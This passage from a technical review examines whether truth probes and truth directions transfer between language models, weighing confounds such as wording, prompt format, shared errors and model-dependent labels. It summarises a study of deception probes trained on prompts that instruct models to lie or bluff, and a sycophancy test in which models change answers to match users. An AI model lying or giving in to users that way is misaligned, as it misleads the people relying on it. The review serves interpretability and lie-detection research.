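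The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a truth direction from one model can push another model toward true answers. It has about half to two-thirds of the effect of the target model's own direction, even when the map between the models is fitted on text unrelated to the questions. Readable information alone would not guarantee this effect. We don't know whether the remaining loss reflects a real difference in how models use truth. Finding out would require steering truthfulness through maps that cover it well, and testing on subjects absent from the texts used to fit those maps.

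## Whether the shared signal is truth

A truth probe can transfer between two models, and a transferred direction can push the second model toward true answers, even if the models share something other than truth. Both models process the same text, so a probe can transfer by detecting anything about that text that correlates with the labels, such as the wording, the prompt format, the difficulty of the question or how many people believe the claim. Experiments can separate most of these explanations, but few studies of transfer between models have tried.

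### Surface wording

A truth probe is unimpressive if a classifier that sees only the text does equally well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated this baseline for several well-known probing results, including Marks and Tegmark's. The text-only classifier used n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words, and had no access to a language model. Garg then measured how much of the remaining room for improvement each probe captured:

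$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{text-only accuracy}}{1 - \text{text-only accuracy}}.$$

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the text-only classifier was near chance, but it reached 0.97–0.99 on statements of the form "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y". A statement that ninety-eight is larger than some other number is probably true, so the words alone are enough to predict most of the answers. High accuracy within these comparison datasets is therefore weak evidence of a truth signal.

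Wording does not explain why the probes transfer between datasets. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on number statements and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. That makes $U$ equal to 0.48/0.51, or 94%. With training on city statements with and without "not" and testing on negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96–0.99.

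Probes can also fail this check. On role-played conversations that reveal a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, the text-only classifier scored 0.92–0.98, and none of the published probes clearly beat it.

Marks and Tegmark tested transfer within one model. Tests between models often use the same dataset, usually TruthfulQA, for both training and testing, so a transferred probe could be detecting wording, such as cautious phrasing, rather than truth. Alpman and Altun compared their transferred probes with two text classifiers on safety tasks. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, both classifiers scored 0.76 and the transferred probes scored 0.95. The same comparison on TruthfulQA would show how much of the transferred probes' 0.82 on that dataset comes from the wording of the answers.

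Another approach is to construct the labels so that the wording of an answer can't predict them. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, took answers that a model had written, appended the word "True" or "False", and trained a probe to detect whether the appended word was right. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the labels would be:

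| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | 1 |
| Canberra | False | 0 |
| Sydney | True | 0 |
| Sydney | False | 1 |

Correct and incorrect answers are split evenly between the two labels, so an answer's length or style alone doesn't predict its label. Bhandari and colleagues trained these probes on TriviaQA in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The probes did better than ordinary correctness probes in five of six tests on other datasets. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, while the new probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

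This design blocks fewer shortcuts than it seems to. Suppose 60% of long answers are correct and 60% of short answers are wrong. Then the rule "long answer with True, or short answer with False" gives the right label 60% of the time. A linear probe can't apply this rule by adding separate signals for length and the appended word, but a small neural network can, and most of Bhandari and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks. Their best linear probes still scored 0.61–0.71 on TriviaQA, so the shortcut can't explain the whole result. Using this design with linear probes would be a useful test of transfer between models, which they did not attempt.

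### Prompt format and length

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports some of the most striking transfer between model families, but for deception rather than truth. Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), using an honest and a lying version of each of 24 facts. After computing relative representations with 48 neutral anchor prompts, Nyoma trained probes on one model at a time to separate lies from honest answers. On the other models, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.933, ranging from 0.87 to 0.98.

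Nyoma prompted the model to lie by telling it that the true answer was wrong in a certain story and that it should stay in character. Nyoma asked direct questions to get honest answers. A probe could therefore classify every answer correctly by distinguishing role-play instructions from direct questions, even if it detected nothing about deception.

Nyoma recognized this problem and added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. When both the model and the format changed between training and testing, the average AUROC was 0.821, so the probes were not just detecting the phrasing of one template. But both formats include an instruction to produce a falsehood, and a probe could detect that instruction.

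The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones, which is a further problem. In a related test across languages, they averaged 73 tokens and the honest ones 43. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87–0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

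The probe therefore ranked nearly all the padded honest prompts as more deceptive than the lies. The added length could be the cause, or the filler itself might have disrupted Phi-3. The padding left Phi-3's honest and lying prompts about 0.35 apart in anchor coordinates, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

The sample is also too small for the number of coordinates. The 24 facts give 48 prompts in each format, and a linear classifier with 48 weights and an intercept can fit almost any labelling of 48 points. The source and target models also received the same facts, so a probe might succeed by recognizing particular texts. One could check this by retraining the probe on random labels for the 48 prompts and testing whether those labels transfer too.

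A better control for format would be an honest prompt with the same form as the lying one, such as a story that calls for the true answer and requires the model to stay in character. The two prompts would then differ by a word or two, so any remaining transfer would be much harder to attribute to format or length.

### Labels that depend on the model

"Paris is in France" is true no matter which model reads it. When the text determines the label, a probe trained on one model can succeed on another by detecting any feature of the text that correlates with the label. Other labels depend on the model, such as whether it will give in when a user disagrees. Detecting features of the text helps predict these labels on a second model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

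Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test used labels of this second kind. The label was 1 if a model changed its answer to match the user's view. On prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' own answers, the models' labels agreed 70% of the time. Chance would produce about 59% agreement, so the kappa given earlier was only 0.26.

To find out why transfer got worse on this task, they changed one ingredient at a time. These are the average AUROCs for mean-difference probes:

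| Probe from | Activations from | Labels from | Prompts opposing both models | All 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | Source | 0.913 | 0.781 |
| Source | Source | Target | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| Source, through the map | Target | Target | 0.798 | 0.707 |
| Target | Target | Target | 0.913 | 0.781 |

On the prompts that opposed both models, switching to the target's labels caused the drop, and moving the probe to the target's activations added almost nothing to it. Alpman and Altun conclude that the direction transferred well and that the models behaved differently.

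But the middle two rows also support a less favourable reading: the probe seems to detect which prompts tend to make models give in, a feature that both models represent. Activations from the target predicted the target's behaviour no better than activations from the source did (0.798 against 0.800), and over all 300 prompts they predicted it worse. A probe that detected the target's own tendency to give in should have done better with the target's activations. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so this reading is tentative.

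Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on questions that a model fails to answer has the same structure. They gave each model 4,000 PopQA questions, sampled one main answer and five more for each, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. The models agreed only moderately on these labels (kappa 0.56 to 0.65). Transferred probes scored 0.87 to 0.93.

A simple calculation shows how much of that score the agreement between models could explain. Suppose we ignored activations and scored each question 1 if the source model failed on it and 0 if it didn't. If both models fail equally often, the AUROC for predicting the target's failures is

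$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2},$$

which gives 0.78 to 0.83 here. The transferred probes did better than this. However, a probe gives graded scores, and a graded measure of how obscure a question is would also beat a yes-or-no record of one model's failures. Sadeghi and Becker do not report the comparison that would settle it, which is how well the source's probe predicts the target's failures from the source's own activations.

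The label also has less to do with truth than it seems to. The models could answer "I don't know", and they declined to answer 68–92% of the "unknown" questions, so the probe may mostly detect when a model is about to decline.

### Mistakes that models share

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they pick up many of the same misconceptions. A probe could transfer well between two models because both represent what people commonly believe, and common belief is usually true.

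Several studies have measured how much models' mistakes overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

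*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar overlap in much larger collections of models. On HELM, a public set of benchmark results, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. The two models have no publicly stated connection. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and its preliminary analysis suggests that instruction tuning strengthens the trend.

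These studies compare answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared truth probes. They trained a separate probe on each of 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and counted how often two models' probes both classified a false claim as true. If the probes make this mistake at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

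$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two probes each accepted 20% of false claims and their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.28, that share would be 8.5%.

When both methods called claims true equally often, the average correlation between mean-difference probes was 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 for the models' own answers. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of models' answers, but only because the probes were more accurate individually. The correlation stayed about the same when the two probes were trained on different examples, so shared training examples did not cause it.

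Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A correlation of this size doesn't require shared misconceptions. Suppose half of the false claims are easy and no probe accepts them, while each probe accepts 40% of the hard half, independently of the other. Both then have an error rate of 20% and both accept 8% of the claims, which gives

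$$\rho = \frac{0.08-0.04}{0.16} = 0.25.$$

Differences in difficulty could therefore explain most of the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues also mention familiar-sounding text as a possible cause. They read activations from the last layer, at the word "Yes" or "No" after the claim, where a probe may mostly detect the model's answer. Earlier layers might give a different result.

The legal questions are better evidence of shared misconceptions, because difficulty alone would not lead models to the same wrong option. Sadeghi and Becker's data also suggest shared misconceptions, but the evidence is less direct. Qwen repeated its own wrong answer on 83 of the 4,000 PopQA questions, and Gemma did so on 576. About 52 questions were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The reported overlap does not show whether the two models gave the same wrong answers.

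### Testing a probe where the models disagree

A truth probe transferred from one model to another could match the facts, or it could match the answers that the source model or the target model gives when asked whether a statement is true. On ordinary test sets, all three are nearly the same.

Suppose two models give the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 statements, and both are right on 850 of those. On the other 100, exactly one model is right: the source on 60 and the target on 40. This is how a probe's accuracy would look under each explanation:

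| The probe matches | Both models right (850) | Both wrong (50) | Only source right (60) | Only target right (40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| The source's verdicts | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 91% |
| The target's verdicts | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 89% |

A probe with 90% overall accuracy could easily be matching either model. The 50 cases that both models get wrong can show whether the probe matches the facts or the judgment the models share, but only the 100 cases where the models disagree can show whether it matches the source model or the target model.

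If the probe matches the target model's true-or-false answers there, the models share a direction that encodes which statements each model treats as true. The map aligns this direction across the models, but which statements it marks as true depends on the target. This would be the best evidence so far for a shared representation of something close to truth.

A match with the source's verdicts would count against the claim that the two models share a representation of truth. The probe has no access to the source's activations on these statements, so it must be detecting something in the target that also influenced the source. For example, the source might label familiar-sounding statements as true, while the target represents familiarity but does not rely on it. The transferred direction would then represent familiarity.

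If the probe instead matches the facts even where both models are wrong, the target's activations may contain correct information that its answers don't reflect. But a text-only classifier might also get these statements right, so one would again need to rule out wording as the explanation.

The probe could also perform at chance on the disagreements, which would suggest that it detects confidence, difficulty or another signal that is useful only when the models agree.

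This test needs many statements. On 100 disagreements, a probe guessing at random would match the target on 40 to 60 about 95% of the time, so the test could detect only a large effect. With 1,000 disagreements, the range narrows to 47–53%, but if the models disagree on 10% of statements, that takes 10,000 statements. Models also tend to disagree on statements where their confidence is low, and a low-confidence verdict may change if the question is reworded. Researchers should therefore ask each model several times and keep only the statements on which both models' verdicts are stable.

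Nobody seems to have run this test on a transferred truth probe. The closest study is *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's activations reveal anything about its own correctness that another model's activations don't. It used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe predicted whether the target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's activations on the question and others used a different model's, but all were trained on the target's correctness labels.

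On the full test sets, another model's activations usually predicted the target model's correctness about as well as the target's own did. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. In transfer studies, a high AUROC for predicting a model's correctness on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't show that the probe detects anything specific to that model.

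Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now worked better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. On mathematics questions, the target's activations had no advantage at any depth, and on one of the two datasets another model's activations mostly worked better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model has memorized, while success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem.

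The factual advantage is small. Averaged over layers, it was 0.015–0.034 AUROC for the three original models in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as another source of activations. The reported percentages imply that even the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. So almost all of the linear signal about correctness disappears when the models disagree, including the signal from the target itself.

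That is discouraging for a disagreement test of transferred probes, but it may not apply to truth probes. Ashuach and colleagues read activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so their probes had to predict whether it would answer correctly. A truth probe reads activations after the model has processed a complete statement, so it might find a much stronger signal of whether the model represents the statement as true.

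### Whether shared belief is enough

One reply is that this is the wrong standard. A model learns about the world only through its training, so its representation of truth can only track what it treats as true. The same goes for people. Two people who wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia still share a concept of truth. If each model has a direction for the statements it treats as true, and a map fitted on neutral text carries one direction onto the other, then the models share a representation of truth in the only sense available to them. On this view, we should also expect them to share some mistakes.

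This seems right if the transferred probe matches the target's verdicts where the models disagree. But the probe would then give a high score to any false statement that the target accepts. Checking one model's probe against another's provides only limited protection. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, a second model's probe disagreed with only about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate of the two.

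The reply does not apply to a probe that detects wording, prompt format or difficulty, since none of these is a belief. It also does not apply to a direction that tracks how often people make a claim, because models can reject common claims, as capable models do with many popular myths. TruthfulQA contains many such myths, and transferred probes score about 0.8 on it, which suggests they detect more than how common a claim is. The probes might still be detecting how myths are usually phrased.

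A cleaner test would use common truths, common myths, obscure truths and obscure falsehoods, all with similar wording. A probe that tracks how common a claim is would score 0.5, or chance, at separating common truths from common myths and obscure truths from obscure falsehoods. A probe that tracks what the model accepts as true would do well on the common statements, but on the obscure ones only as far as the model knows the answers.

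## How training makes truth representations alike or different

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text that isn't labeled as true or false. If it ends up with a truth signal, the signal probably helped with prediction. Models trained on different text will therefore represent truth similarly only if the same signal helped predict each model's training text.

### Why predicting text could require a truth signal

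*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

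They built an artificial language to test this. Each sequence has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, and each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise both are random. Suppose a model has memorized all the correct attributes and has to predict the second one in a sequence. If it ignores whether the first was correct, the best it can do is give the correct answer a probability of about $\rho$. If it checks, it knows which kind of sequence it is in. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

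$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all of them are.

A transformer with one layer can do the check by cancellation. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. Write $e$ for the vectors that mark tokens as inputs and $u$ for those that mark tokens as predictions. In a simplified version of the trained network, the subject and the attribute together contribute

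$$\alpha\,\big(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x\big) + \beta\,\big(u_{g(x)} - u_y\big).$$

If the attribute is correct, both brackets are zero. If it is wrong, both are nonzero and the activation is longer. The network then normalizes the activation, rescaling it to a fixed length, which shrinks the rest of the activation more when the attribute is wrong.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the attention layer halves the sum above, and the rest of the activation consists of two coordinates equal to 1. After a correct attribute, the activation has length $\sqrt{2}$, so normalization scales those two coordinates to 0.71. After a wrong one, the length is $\sqrt{6}$ and they become 0.41. One of the two coordinates marks the token's position and is the same for every statement before normalization, so afterward a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones using that coordinate alone. The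 same rescaling makes the network's prediction of the second attribute more confident when the first was correct.

In networks that learned all their weights, with $\rho$ at 0.99, memorization took fewer than 1,000 batches of training, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The signal appeared later in training when 99.9% of sequences were true, and did not appear when all of them were. Small transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same two stages. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of these transformers on a single type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain how a truth direction could cover many subjects.

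Large models fit the account in some ways. When Llama-3-8B had to say which language someone speaks, two false sentences beforehand made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding the difference between its average true and false activations mostly made the correct answer more likely again. Saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, show how the signal developed during training. The probe here had to detect whether the preceding statements were true:

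| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew along with the model's knowledge rather than appearing suddenly afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, and they say their mechanism is probably one of several.

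Their support for the premise is weaker. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked false, and if one event was false, the chance that another in the same article was also false rose to about 4.3%. This would barely help a model, because knowing the status of one event gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about another, roughly 500 times less than if every article were entirely true or entirely false. The labels also don't measure falsehood well. They record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. Falsehoods may cluster much more on the wider web, where whole sites promote conspiracy theories, but data from news articles can't show that.

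### Learning truth by learning about authors

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a related explanation. Text comes from many sources, and the accurate ones tend to resemble each other in style or in the facts they agree on. To predict how such a source will continue, a model needs some representation of the group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona.

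Joshi and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a chat model, to predict from a TruthfulQA question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. The best probes reached an F1 score of about 65%, somewhat better than guessing. The model had not answered yet, so the probes cannot have detected whether its answer was true. The researchers think the probes picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Such a signal could easily transfer between models without being a representation of truth.

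Fine-tuning gave more direct evidence. After training on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, Alpaca's share of truthful answers to unrelated ones rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. A fifth of the dataset was enough for the full improvement, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly selects among answers the model could already give. But human judges found a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%, and on a separate set of misconceptions the share rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn this pattern without learning anything about truth.

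"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports one of the few experiments that change the training data and measure the effect on how a model represents truth. The training data was arithmetic with invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same expression might equal 5 under the true rule and 1 under the false rule. Each line of text named the "agent" that wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were nearly always truthful and others nearly always untruthful. In the other, every agent was truthful about some operators and not others, so there was no group of generally truthful agents. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer truthfully worked better on new operators in the first version. Only in that version did the model also treat a truthful agent as truthful on an operator it had never seen that agent use.

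The trained model also computed both the true and the false answer. Just before it responded, probes could read the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%, far above the controls. This held whichever kind of agent the model was imitating. A text predictor may therefore represent the true answer simply as what one group of sources would say.

If a model detects falsehood by comparing a statement with facts it has memorized, two models should share a representation of truth wherever they have memorized the same facts. If it instead detects what kind of author would write the statement, they should share one wherever their training texts associate the same styles with accuracy. Plainly worded falsehoods would help distinguish these two explanations, because they conflict with memorized facts without sounding like an unreliable source.

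### Arguments for a common representation

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect representations in general to converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for models that can do many tasks. Larger models can search more of the possible representations and are more likely to find the best one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

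Negation shows how the argument about tasks could apply to truth. A model that only read affirmative sentences could rely on whether a city and a country belong together. That shortcut fails once the model has to handle "not", fiction and quoted lies, so a representation closer to truth becomes more useful. This is a reason to expect capable models to contain similar information, but they need not arrange it in the same way, as Braun and colleagues' linear networks show.

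A mathematical result goes further. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in a large family of models, the learned representation is fixed up to a linear map. For a next-token predictor, the reasoning is short. Let $f(x)$ be the final activation after text $x$, and $u_y$ the vector that the model uses to score token $y$. The model's probabilities are

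$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_y\cdot f(x))}{\sum_z \exp(u_z\cdot f(x))}.$$

Comparing each token with a reference token, 0, removes the sum:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)} = (u_y - u_0)\cdot f(x).$$

Choose as many tokens as the activation has coordinates, and stack the differences $u_y-u_0$ into a matrix $U$. If a second model gives exactly the same probabilities, then $U'f'(x) = Uf(x)$, and so

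$$f'(x) = (U')^{-1}U\,f(x).$$

The two models' final activations differ only by a linear map, so a truth probe on one has an exact counterpart on the other. *All or None* (2024) extends this kind of argument to linear properties, showing that under suitable conditions, either all next-token predictors with the same output distribution have a given linear property or none do.

The argument requires both models to have the same vocabulary and width, and their token vectors to vary enough for $U$ and $U'$ to be invertible. It also covers only the final activation, while truth probes usually work best in the middle layers. Later layers could undo many transformations of a middle layer, including nonlinear ones, without changing any output.

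Real models also never agree exactly, and approximate agreement guarantees much less. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ for topic and $t$ for truth, where $t$ is 1 or −1. With three tokens, let the log-odds be

$$\log\frac{p(1)}{p(0)} = a, \qquad \log\frac{p(2)}{p(0)} = 0.01\,t.$$

A second model that leaves out $t$ would make almost the same predictions. When the three tokens are about equally likely, the divergence between the two models is only about 0.00001 nats, even though the first has a perfect truth direction and the second has none. In general, two models can nearly agree on log-odds while their representations differ greatly along any direction in which the token vectors hardly vary. Truth could easily be such a direction, since it has little effect on most next tokens.

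The proof by Roeder and colleagues also doesn't show whether a shared direction represents truth, because it relates two learned representations to each other rather than to the variables behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of proof.

### Theories based on the structure of the data

Two theories from 2026 try to explain similarity by what the training data have in common. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat an activation as a sum of attributes plus noise:

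$$h(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attributes of }x} m_i\,a_i + \text{noise}.$$

Every model uses the same list of attributes for an input, but each has its own weights $m_i$ and directions $a_i$. This explains why different models can represent the same inputs as closely related but at different exact distances. Noise should shrink as an input becomes more common in training, and Bangachev and colleagues found that representations of frequent words are more alike across models than those of rare words. Their results suggest that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise.

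They also use this to explain why truth directions become clearer in larger models, which usually learn from more data. If the same rule holds for statements, truth directions should transfer between models better for well-known facts than for obscure ones. But the theory assumes that the attributes depend only on the input, and truth doesn't easily fit that assumption. Nothing in the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" shows whether it is true. A model has to know the answer, and two models may have learned different ones.

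Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, used artificial languages whose sentences have several levels of structure. Two languages share the upper, more abstract levels but have different words and low-level rules. The best way to predict the next token is to infer the abstract levels from the words, then work back down to the next word. When they trained a separate transformer on each language, the two models represented a sentence and its translation most similarly in the middle layers, as the theory predicts. With less training data, a network learns the rules only up to a certain level, so it has less abstract structure in common with other networks. That would explain why representations converge as models improve.

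The theory applies to truth only if truth is one of these abstract levels. This can't be tested with the artificial languages, because their sentences are neither true nor false. Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity, where two representations have the same neighbourhood structure, from alignment, where they use the same coordinates. In a single network trained on both languages, alignment appeared once enough training sentences mixed the two. Separately trained networks have no such mixed text to align their coordinates.

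### Reasons to expect differences

None of these arguments implies that a model will represent truth rather than popular belief. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. If most of one corpus repeats a myth and most of another rejects it, two models trained on them could develop the same mechanism, but one could represent the myth as true and the other as false.

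Filtering the data could have a larger effect. The benefit of checking for truth, $H(\rho)$, disappears as false text becomes rare, and Ravfogel and colleagues' networks took longer to develop the signal when false sequences were less common. If a developer removed nearly all unreliable text, its model's truth signal might be weaker than in competitors' models, or might appear later in training. However, this prediction comes from very small networks, and careful filtering would still leave fiction, jokes and reported errors in ordinary text.

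Random variation in training also produces differences. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a three-layer network from five random starting points, four of the networks computed whether the first attribute was correct at the attribute itself, then copied the result to the next subject. The fifth made the comparison directly at the next subject. A truth probe placed at the attribute would have worked on only some of the networks, even though all five had learned from the same kind of data. Large models have many more layers and probably more ways to compute the same signal, so researchers who probe a single token may miss a similarity between models that exists at another token.

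Fine-tuning adds deliberate differences, since each company rewards the behaviour it prefers. It can shift where truth directions work, as Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic lies. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's answers a great deal even when it only affects which of its existing answers the model selects. In that case, two chat models could behave differently and still have similar truth representations.

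### Copies that differ only in their random start

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters, trained from different random starting points. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned features. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the copies' activations, it explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, as expected if nothing in training fixes the axes.

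However, a high reconstruction score does not show that the copies have the same features. In a much smaller model from the same paper, an autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise that had the same averages and covariances as real activations. It explained about 98–99% of the variance in the rotated activations of other copies, so most of the recovery could come from matching the overall spread of the activations.

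Comparing individual features is more useful. In Pythia-70m, the paper measured the correlation between each feature's strength in one copy and its strength in another on the same text. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. The partial match could reflect real differences between the copies or the autoencoder's sensitivity to small errors in the rotation. The paper did not test representations of truth, and a truth direction with little variance could be in the part that matches well or the part that doesn't.

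Even so, this is a useful baseline for comparing different companies' models. If two copies of one model match imperfectly after a rotation, a similarly imperfect match between Llama and Gemma would not show that their developers' choices caused the difference. Studies of transferred truth probes rarely include such a baseline.

### Models that read different languages

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so their similarity might come from shared documents. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this overlap by comparing models that were each trained on a single language. The main models had 125 million parameters and separate vocabularies, and English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text.

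They fitted a rotation between each pair of models using translated sentences. For new sentences, the rotated activation was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation. As in Alpman and Altun's experiments, more flexible maps reproduced the activations more accurately but did worse at the task, which here was finding the correct translation.

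The second model could also use the rotated activations. For example, as the German model read "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist" ("The capital of Italy is"), the researchers replaced its activations at the country's name with rotated activations from the English model reading about France, then checked whether "Paris" became more likely. Over all pairs of countries, the intended capital became more likely 85% of the time, compared with 98% using the German model's own activations for the other country and about 50% using random activations. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotation worked at least 66% of the time.

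The paper describes this as flipping the model's prediction, but the test required only that the intended answer become more likely. It is also unclear how much of the fact came from the English model, since the rotation may have transferred only the idea of France and the German model may have supplied the capital. In either case, a rotation could map between the two models' representations of the same country, even though the models had no training language in common.

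This makes it unlikely that shared documents explain all the similarity between models. The texts still describe the same world, and probably many of the same events and places, so common subject matter remains a good explanation. Zhou and colleagues also found that similarity increased as training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, including between models of equal size. This is evidence that general representations converge, at least among small models.

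It doesn't follow that the models share a representation of truth. A country is part of what a sentence is about, so any model trained on text about France needs to represent it, whereas truth is a relation between the sentence and what the model has learned. The experiment would test for shared truth representations much more directly if the researchers trained a truth probe on the English model and used the same rotation to apply it to the German one. Because the English and German statements would have no wording in common, this would also rule out many of the shortcuts that affect tests in one language.

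### Base models and their descendants

Two models can also represent truth similarly because one was built from the other. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied several base models and the chat or image-and-text models built from them. They trained a separate probe on each attention head's output to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, and called the probe's accuracy that head's "Truth Score".

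When both models were scored on comparable data, attention heads' scores in a base model correlated with their scores in its descendants at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models were scored on different datasets, the correlations in the Vicuna family were 0.51 to 0.64. Fine-tuning had barely changed the heads' weights, which probably explains most of the similarity. When the heads that scored well in Vicuna-7B were strengthened in its descendant LLaVA-1.5, the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions fell from 7.0% to 5.4%.

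The correlation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which have no common ancestor, was only 0.10. Choi and colleagues infer that separately trained models do not universally share truthful heads. But they compared heads by position, pairing, for example, the fifth head in one model's tenth layer with the fifth head in the other's tenth layer. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* lists reordering them among the changes that do not affect what a transformer computes. Two models that differ only in the order of their heads could therefore also have a low correlation.

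Choi and colleagues then rotated Vicuna's probes towards Mistral's with a Procrustes map, and scored Mistral's heads with the rotated probes. The correlation with Mistral's own Truth Scores rose to 0.31. They conclude that the two models partly share this kind of truthfulness but represent it in different coordinates.

The increase is hard to interpret. The map still pairs heads by position, which could hide a real correspondence. But the researchers fitted it to probes already trained on truth labels in both models, and rotating Vicuna's probes towards Mistral's could raise the correlation even if the models had nothing in common. Fitting the map to neutral text would avoid this problem, and repeating the procedure with randomly re-paired heads would show how large the effect is.

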